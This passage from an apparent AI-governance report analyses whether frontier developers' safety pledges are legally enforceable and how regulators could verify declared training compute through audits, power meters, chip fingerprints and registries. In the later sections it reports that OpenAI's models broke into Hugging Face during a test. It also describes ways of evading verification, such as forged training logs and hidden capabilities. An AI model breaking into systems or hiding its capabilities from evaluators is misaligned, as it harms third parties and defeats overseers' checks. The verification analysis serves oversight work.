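| A hospital | Spent $2 million connecting the model to its records | Good, unless its contract excludes promises made elsewhere |
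| A safety researcher | Turned down a better-paid job to join the developer | Fair, if the developer used the pledge to recruit staff |
| A rival developer | Delayed its own model | Poor, because the pledge did not ask rivals to wait |
| A resident who fears a cyberattack | Nothing | None |

The hospital's contract may well contain the exclusion, because commercial contracts often state that they are the parties' entire agreement.

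A plaintiff who wins might still not get the safeguard back. Section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy. In *Kajima v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), the California Supreme Court gave a wrongly rejected bidder the cost of preparing its bid but not its lost profits. A court might likewise award the hospital its $2 million and leave the developer free to release the model without safeguard X.

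OpenAI made a similar pledge in September 2026, after Florida asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models and, according to spokesperson Drew Pusateri, would restart only with additional safeguards. If Florida had withdrawn its request because of this pledge, it could plausibly have argued that it relied on it. But the request was still pending in mid-November, and "additional safeguards" leaves OpenAI to decide which ones and how many. A court order containing the promise would protect Florida better, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys an order.

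### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came closer than any other to testing whether a frontier developer must keep its founding promises. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He alleged that its leaders had promised to keep it a nonprofit and then turned it into a business.

Musk's first complaint, filed in a California state court in February 2024, included claims for breach of contract and promissory estoppel. He withdrew it that June and sued in federal court in August. By the trial, the case was mainly about breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted $150 billion in damages and Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against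 OpenAI*.

The $38 million Elon Musk gave OpenAI was much stronger evidence of reliance than most people could offer, but the promise itself was harder to establish. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued there had never been a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims without deciding whether they had merit. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Since he sued in August 2024, the alleged harm had to date from after August 2021 for the trust claim and after August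 2022 for the enrichment claim. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier.

A plaintiff could have the same difficulty with a safety pledge that a developer abandons gradually. Suppose the developer narrows a safeguard in 2026, makes it optional in 2027 and removes it in 2030. If a customer waits for the removal before suing, a court may decide that the breach was already obvious in 2027.

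Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported in July that Musk's company xAI had appealed against OpenAI, but that appeal is in a separate trade secrets case.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they can act where no donor or customer has a claim. This gave the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, influence over its plan to restructure. In September 2025 they told OpenAI's board in a letter that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

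The restructuring went ahead that October. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, which set out the commitments it had obtained, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The main safety terms concern who makes decisions and what they may consider:

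- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

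California's memorandum also commits OpenAI to continue measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but doesn't specify the measures.

These terms are much harder to abandon than a blog post, but they don't contain a promise like the one about safeguard X. The committee can stop a release but has no duty to. If it reviewed a model that lacked safeguard X and allowed the release, OpenAI would probably have kept to the terms. OpenAI would be in breach if its directors overruled the committee, or if they approved the release because they were worried about revenue. The second breach would be hard to prove without minutes or emails showing what the directors discussed.

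The two attorneys general are the most likely enforcers. California could sue to enforce the memorandum as an agreement, and both states can use their powers over charities. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its two claims were for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the memorandum.

Shareholders have a narrower route. Under Delaware law, those with at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue over its directors' duty to balance profit with its public purpose. At the $852 billion valuation CBS News reported in May, that would be about $17 billion of OpenAI stock. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, so OpenAI's planned public offering would let far more investors sue. Members of the public can't sue under this rule, even if a model seriously harms them.

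### False statements to the US government

The federal government has unusually strong remedies against developers that make false declarations when selling to it. Suppose a developer bids to supply a model to a federal agency for $10 million. It states in the procurement file that safeguard X blocks 95 percent of attacks in a named test, although its own results show 60 percent.

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement does not have to be under oath. An individual can go to prison for up to five years.

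In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court described a material statement as one that has a natural tendency to influence an official decision, or is capable of influencing it. The 95 percent figure could influence a choice between bidders, so it would probably be material even if the procurement officer never read that page. Prosecutors would still have to prove that whoever supplied the figure knew it was false, so an employee who copied it from the wrong spreadsheet would not be guilty.

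Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false demand for government payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look at its test results. An employee who has seen the 60 percent result can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered.

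The false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) arose from the death of a teenager treated at a mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required qualifications or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be misleading if it leaves out violations of important requirements, but it called the materiality standard "demanding". Labelling a requirement as a condition of payment doesn't by itself make it material. If the government knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence the violation was immaterial.

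In the example, the developer would face a serious risk of liability if the contract required the safeguard to block at least 90 percent of attacks. It would have a better defence if the agency learned of the 60 percent result but kept using the model and paid every invoice.

A compute figure is less likely to affect payment. Suppose the same file gives training compute as 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the developer knows it was 6 × 10^25. An agency that wants a model to summarise documents would probably pay the same either way. But if the agency's rules required a security review for any model above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the lower figure could have influenced its decision to skip the review. The figure would then be material under section 1001, and perhaps under the False Claims Act if the agency would not have paid for an unreviewed model.

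The Justice Department pursued MORSECORP, a defence contractor, over a security score that the company had calculated itself. In 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its cybersecurity controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, but the company did not correct it until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the allegations. A frontier developer could face a similar case if it gave an agency an outdated capability or security figure, the figure mattered to payment, and the developer had learned that it was wrong.

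### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

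Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
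4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

Although the signatories wrote that companies "should" have robust controls, which sounds like a recommendation, they ended with what sounds like a promise: "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

The accord is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it isn't legally binding because it imposes no penalties, creates no federal requirement and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. The government also doesn't appear to have promised anything in return, so the accord would be difficult to enforce as a contract.

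Promissory estoppel fits slightly better. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so they could hardly deny expecting customers to take notice. A customer would still have to show that it bought a model because of the accord and lost money when the developer ignored it. The government could argue that it held back from regulating because of the companies' promises, but this would be hard to show because Trump said on the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

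The promise of an external audit is also weaker than it looks. National Law Review points out that the accord names no auditors, sets no standard for their independence or methods, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly consultant for a week, keep the report secret and claim to have complied. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called the commitments "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She argued that the government should instead enforce existing laws on deception, hacking and defective products.

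The companies made the promises more specific on 3 December. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They promised only to "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by that later date to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year, but not whether the auditor is competent.

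The new dates don't make the accord enforceable, but other laws can still apply to what a company says about it:

- If a company tells the federal AI task force in January that it has hired an auditor, knowing that it hasn't, it risks prosecution under section 1001. Prosecutors would need to identify a decision that the lie could have influenced, such as whether to recommend mandatory audits.
- If it tells customers the same thing, it may break the laws against deceptive practices.
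- If it writes the audit into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, it has to carry it out.

A company that admits it has missed the deadline would avoid the first two problems, so it would have a fairly complete defence to breaking the accord unless it had made the same promise in a more binding form.

Congress could change this. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously committed to them, so those steps would require little extra from the signatories.

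### A lawsuit to stop development

The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026 are using the companies' declarations as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous, not as promises to enforce. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a warning in an Anthropic securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also cites Musk's remark in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation.

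The plaintiffs argue that developing ever more capable models without being able to control them violates California's Unfair Competition Law. They say this conduct conflicts with state policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They expect the companies to blame the models, so they also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

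This approach doesn't require a broken promise, but the plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants* reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm. The companies could also object that a warning about a possible future accident doesn't prove that today's training is unlawful. Treating candid warnings as admissions might discourage developers from publishing them, although securities law would still require listed companies to disclose their main risks.

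The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, and no judge appears to have ruled on it by early December. The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model. To enforce that, the court would need a way to compare capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so even an order that named a benchmark would have to specify how to run it.

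## How can a declared figure be checked?

A duty to declare accurate figures matters only if somebody can find out that a figure is wrong. An inspector can check a declared training run against the developer's records, cloud bills and electricity use. It is much harder to confirm that the developer has declared every run.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with the same difficulty. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the declarations. The agency's training slides distinguish *correctness*, meaning that a country has not diverted the material it declared, from *completeness*, meaning that it has no undeclared material.

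A country can declare some of its nuclear material accurately and hide the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 (US Department of Energy, 2021). In 1995, the agency's board reaffirmed that inspections should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct.

A developer's declarations can be correct but incomplete, for example if it reports three training runs accurately and omits a fourth. It can also omit part of a single run, for instance by reporting its pre-training compute but not the compute it used to generate private training data.

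According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an inspector checking declared work has to confirm that the developer trained its models as it said and that its test results are genuine. To detect undeclared work, the inspector has to account for the use of every known data centre and then look for hidden ones. Computation is harder to trace than uranium, because inspectors can still weigh uranium years later, while a finished computation leaves only records, which the developer usually holds.

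### Comparing the developer's own figures

The easiest check is to calculate the same figure in several ways. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare an estimate based on the model's parameters and training tokens with one based on the hardware. The regulator could also make its own estimate by calculating processor-hours from the electricity the training run consumed.

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. It says it trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. At that speed, 16,000 of them could perform at most 1.24 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

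| Basis of the estimate | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Declared parameters and tokens | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Declared processors and time, at the declared 40 percent utilisation | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Declared processors and time, at 20 percent utilisation | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Declared processors and time, at 7 percent utilisation | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |

The declared figure is consistent with the parameter and token counts but not with the hardware. For the figure to be right, the processors would have had to run at about 7 percent of their peak speed, but the developer reports 40 percent, and language model training usually achieves at least 20 percent.

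The inspector would need the records of individual jobs to find out what caused the mismatch. The developer may have trained on 83 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or spent most of the processor time generating private training data, which counts towards the EU total. It may also have used the processors partly to serve customers and reported the hours carelessly.

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The gap here is about 5.5-fold, large enough to justify further questions.

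A developer that lied more carefully would pass this check. If the developer had claimed 2,900 processors instead of 16,000, the hardware estimate would also have come to 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies all the inputs.

### Cloud bills, electricity and training logs

To catch that lie, the inspector needs a figure from someone other than the developer. If the developer rented its processors, the cloud provider's billing records show how many and for how long. They can also show the likely kind of work, since a customer that rents tens of thousands of processors on a fast network for months is probably training a large model.

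The electricity meter is another source of evidence. If each processor, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 16,000 processors would use about 48 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, and 2,900 would use about 9.

Cloud records give only an upper limit on the size of a run, because a customer may not have used everything it rented. A developer could also split a run between several cloud providers or use its own data centres. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help to obtain their records. They suggest developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance.

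The developer's training logs contain more detail, and the European Commission can request them under its information powers. But in a cluster of 100,000 processors, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and a log for each processor would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend accepting averages for the whole run. A regulator could still request the full logs for a few randomly chosen days and compare the interruptions with maintenance records and electricity meter readings. Forging logs that match both would take considerable effort.

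### Looking for undeclared runs

A regulator looking for undeclared runs can start with the companies capable of them. Cloud providers could identify customers that rent more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. The regulator could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales and satellite images. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

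A cluster of that size contains about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 10^25 operations in about three days, so the fact that a company owns one is weak evidence of what it has trained.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator records its workloads and shows that enough processor time went to other uses to rule out a large training run. On the cluster of 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 8 percent of a year's processor time, so the operator would have to account for more than 92 percent to rule one out. Ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP would require accounting for more than 99 percent.

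Scher and Thiergart also propose keeping chips in small groups whose outside connections are too slow for the groups to train a model together. This would avoid some of the accounting, but operators would have to arrange their data centres differently.

### Repeating parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for checking both correctness and completeness. It would work as follows:

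1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a short digital fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, containing the training data, the settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each one.
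4. The inspectors repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript would have produced the saved model.

Governments would also track chip sales so that a developer could not keep a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spends a year on an undeclared run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. At full speed, the run would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total. The chance that none of *n* randomly chosen chips was used in the run is 0.96^*n*, which falls below 10 percent at 57 chips. Shavit's figure is 60 a year, slightly higher because some chips will not have saved a fingerprint recently. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the number rises to 771.

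Inspectors could not use this method to enforce a threshold exactly. A fingerprint taken before a run passed the limit does not show that the developer broke it, since the developer might have stopped the run at that point. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches at least twice the limit.

The system depends on chips that can record fingerprints securely, and many chips already in use can't. Erben and colleagues say the necessary technology does not exist yet. The system would also need governments, chipmakers and cloud providers around the world to cooperate.

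A developer might also forge the transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces several tests for this. In the most direct test, an inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If a developer had forged 10 percent of the segments between checkpoints, an inspector who reran 30 segments chosen at random would have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that was forged.

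Repeating training segments takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues also use a test based on memorisation that needs less. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and this advantage then fades. If a checkpoint doesn't show it on the text that supposedly came just before, the developer probably skipped that text. The developer must also fix the random starting point and the order of the data in advance. Otherwise it could choose a starting point or invent data that leads to the finished model.

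These tests added as little as 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run. If the transcript passes, an inspector can count the parameters and tokens directly and calculate the training compute. The transcript might not include the compute used to generate the data beforehand.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on small language models, including GPT-2, and do not claim that the methods would catch every forger. The inspector also has to see the training data and the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

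Even an honest developer can't easily repeat a large training run exactly, because processors round numbers slightly differently and the differences accumulate. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check that compares the adjustments calculated during training and allows for the differences that hardware causes between honest runs. Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data, but according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs.

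### What a power meter can show

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an inspector could find hidden training by measuring electricity. This method is attractive because the inspector can own the meter, whereas the developer controls the software that reports what a chip is doing.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 processor and used it to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. When they disguised the training, their detector missed many examples of the disguise that was hardest to detect until they added a rule designed to catch it.

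An inspector who records the declared work and then looks for anything different does not have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this with the supply current of one H200 GPU and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within a few seconds. But the model had only 168 million parameters, and the method depends on the recording containing only declared work. If the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector made the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal.

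Inspectors may only be able to measure the power use of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in simulated power readings. It relies on the regular rise and fall in power as processors alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

A meter is less useful for checking how much computation took place, because the energy each operation needs varies with the number format and the data. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 processors, they put this limit, in the worst case, at 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden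 work may use a faster format. Under the most restrictive conditions, which included re-running the declared work, it fell to about 6 percent.

If the same 6 percent applied to the 16,000 H100s in the earlier example, a developer could still hide about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That would be a small part of California's threshold but most of the EU's.

### Estimates from outside

People without access to a developer's records can estimate how much compute it used to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI does this for many models, using published details, reports about hardware and comparisons with similar models. It estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4.

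Epoch also rates its confidence in each estimate, and even its most confident rating allows for an error of about threefold in either direction. For GPT-4, that range would run from 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25, so the estimate would not settle which side of the EU threshold the model was on. Outside estimates are more useful for finding large discrepancies. If a developer declared 9 × 10^24 and Epoch estimated fifty times that, the Commission would have good reason to ask for the records.

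Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance, since models trained with more compute generally do better. This could help with spot checks of models supposedly well below the threshold. But an efficient developer would look as if it had under-reported its compute, and a wasteful one could hide a large training run because its model's results would be mediocre.

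### Repeating a capability test

An evaluator with access to a model can repeat the developer's test, but a different score does not necessarily show that the developer's claim was false. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Epoch AI, which created the set, tested the released version in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent.

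OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different set of problems. A customer choosing a model would still have learned more from Epoch's test, because it was run on the version on sale.

Evaluators can also write new tasks of the same kind, in case the developer trained on the old ones. Suppose a model solved 90 percent of 200 published tasks but only 80 percent of 100 new ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Evaluators would still have to show that the new tasks were no harder.

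To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs a version without refusal safeguards, because the released model may refuse a request that it could carry out. Even then, as Choi and colleagues note, a developer can hide a model's capabilities from tests that examine only its answers.

### Auditors, incident reports and whistleblowers

An auditor can check whether a developer's safety practices match its declarations. To test a claim of constant monitoring, the auditor can compare a random sample of test sessions with the logs. If 1 percent of sessions had no monitor, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

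This check works only if the developer's list of sessions is complete. Tests that staff ran outside the normal system may be missing from both the list and the logs. The auditor can compare the list with the records of processor use, which should also show the unlisted sessions. An auditor with access to unredacted documents, as Illinois will require, is better able to find such gaps than one who reads only published reports.

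Incident reports reveal failures that planned checks missed, as in the attack on Hugging Face. But a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a developer's tests are isolated, because the developer may not have noticed a failure. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Reports from victims are valuable because they don't depend on the developer's monitoring.

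A whistleblower can reveal things that nobody wrote down, or explain what the records mean. Logs may show that a developer ran a dangerous-capability test four times, while an employee might know that a manager ordered the repeats because the first three results would have delayed a release. Employees may also know about an undeclared run, because large runs involve many people. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

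Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they are easier to introduce than secure chips. But Baker and colleagues caution that how well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the organisation. An employee may also be mistaken or know only some of the facts, so an inspector would still need documents or logs to confirm the report.

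### The Hyundai and Kia fuel-economy case

Carmakers in the United States test their own cars' fuel economy and report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats only a fraction of the tests.

In 2012, after drivers complained that their Hyundais used more fuel than advertised, the EPA audited the Hyundai Elantra. The agency's results differed from the company's, so it extended the investigation to other cars made by Hyundai and its affiliate Kia.

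The problem was in a preliminary measurement, in which a driver lets the car coast on a track and engineers work out the air and road resistance from how quickly it slows down. A laboratory then sets its test rollers to match that resistance. If the resistance figure is too low, the engine does less work on the rollers and the car appears to use less fuel than it does. The US government alleged that the companies had chosen favourable results instead of averaging many tests, and had used runs helped by a tailwind. The companies blamed procedural errors.

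In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel economy ratings of about 900,000 cars sold in the United States, mostly by one or two miles per gallon. They offered owners payments for the extra fuel, plus 15 percent for the inconvenience. Someone who drove 15,000 miles in a car that achieved 26 miles per gallon instead of 27 would have bought about 21 extra gallons. At $3.50 a gallon, the payment would have been about $86, including the 15 percent. The companies later agreed to a settlement with owners worth up to $395 million.

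In 2014, the companies agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty to settle with the federal government and California. They also gave up greenhouse gas credits worth more than $200 million, because the wrong figures had also made their cars' emissions look lower. They agreed to spend about $50 million to prevent further errors, including by setting up an independent group to oversee their testing.

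If an AI regulator recalculates training compute from the developer's token count, it will reproduce any error in that count, just as a laboratory that used Hyundai's resistance figure would reproduce the error in that figure. The regulator needs to measure some of the inputs itself or obtain them from someone other than the developer.

The EPA can check Hyundai's figures by testing another Elantra, but a frontier training run happens once and may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to repeat. Inspectors therefore have to rely on records or repeat small parts of the run. Carmakers also follow a government test procedure, whereas AI developers often choose their own capability tests.

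Drivers could notice Hyundai and Kia's error whenever they bought fuel. A customer using an AI model has no comparable way to notice that training it took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24, or that the developer skipped a safety test. The harm to drivers was also small and easy to calculate, so the companies could compensate them afterwards. A developer could not compensate the victims of a catastrophic accident in the same way, so its safety claims need checking before a release.

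## How should a registry of frontier training runs be designed?

A registry is an official record of models or training runs, built from developers' filings. It would give inspectors a figure to check. The California and New York statutes don't list training compute among the required filings, even though compute decides whether those laws apply. With a useful registry, developers would probably file a short notice before each large training run and a full count of the compute afterwards. The figures would go to the regulator, with only a range made public.

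### Two proposals

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register generative models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data.

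A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose its registration, and it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. Buyers such as hospitals would therefore ask for proof of registration before buying a model, so enforcement would cost the government little. But de-registration would also punish customers. If a developer misstated the size of its training data, a hospital that had built the model into its records system would have to switch it off. A regulator would hesitate to order that, so a registry also needs smaller penalties.

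*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield later helped to write, proposes a more detailed design. The registry would collect the number of parameters, the training compute, the amount and type of training data, a general description of the architecture and hardware, security measures, test results, and how the developer monitors the model after release. The paper also proposes fining developers a percentage of turnover and requiring customers to check that a model is registered.

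Neither proposal includes a licence or a safety standard. A developer could register a model it knew was dangerous, and the registry itself would give the government no power to stop the release.

### What governments have tried

New York has come closest to an American registry. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must contain:

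- the developer's name and any other names it does business under
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- its owners, meaning anyone with at least 5 percent of a private company (including some former owners) or at least 50 percent of a listed one
- three contacts for government inquiries

The list includes no compute figures or models, so it is a registry of companies. A developer that starts another frontier run has nothing to update. The office in charge can require more information, which could include compute figures.

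The Act sets no fixed fee. Large developers share the cost of running the scheme "pro rata", but the section doesn't define the term, which could mean equally or in proportion to something such as revenue. The first filings are due by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened.

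A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company the section covers. The attorney general could perhaps seek a larger penalty, because the Act separately penalizes failure to submit a "compliant document". A well-funded start-up without much revenue does not have to register, however much compute it uses.

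China's system mainly concerns AI's effect on public opinion. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider files its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use and a self-assessment. It must report any change within ten working days. A provider that files false material can lose its registration and, in serious cases, pay up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

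In August 2023, China extended this duty to generative AI services for the public, regardless of training compute, and added a security assessment. In practice, officials review these services before launch, so the filing works more like a licence. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer tests at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 302 services by the end of 2024.

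The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the only one of these schemes that would have required reports on training runs. Its proposed rule of September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about matters such as security and safety tests. The rule was meant to implement an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and the bureau appears never to have adopted the rule.

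### Before, during or after training?

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before releasing it publicly. By then, a developer has tested the model and counted the compute used to fine-tune it. Earlier filings would contain rougher figures, and many would cover models that are never released.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers at first only have to notify the government before training. Regulators might later require a risk assessment and eventually approve each run, as they do with rocket launches. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate the advanced chips it needed. That sanction could work before any harm occurred, but it would have little effect on a company that already owned enough chips.

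The case for requiring developers to register models before release has become stronger since 2024. McKernon and colleagues accepted that a model could cause harm before release, but thought that earlier registration would need much more government infrastructure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. If registration were required only at release, a registry might have had no entry for an experimental model.

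Filing during training, as the Commerce Department proposed, would reveal runs that grow larger than planned. But quarterly reports alone would be too infrequent, because a 60-day run can begin and end between two of them.

A registry can combine these options. Before training, the developer would file its planned compute, start date and location. It would report during the run only if the plan changed substantially, and would file the full compute count within 30 days of finishing. This would resemble the EU's early notification, but with a fixed deadline for replacing the estimate. At a threshold of 10^26, it would produce few filings. Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year.

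### Models or runs?

An entry for each model would let customers check what they were buying and help a regulator connect an incident to the model that caused it. But one name can cover many models. GPT-3 was originally a family of eight, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty by 2024. They propose letting developers register families of models and submit a new full filing only when a version exceeds the family's most capable member by about 20 percent in size, compute, data or certain dangerous capabilities.

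That rule has a loophole. If each new version uses 19 percent more compute than the last, the fourth will use twice as much as the original without triggering a full filing. The twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues also propose would reveal the increase eventually, but measuring the 20 percent from the last full filing would be simpler.

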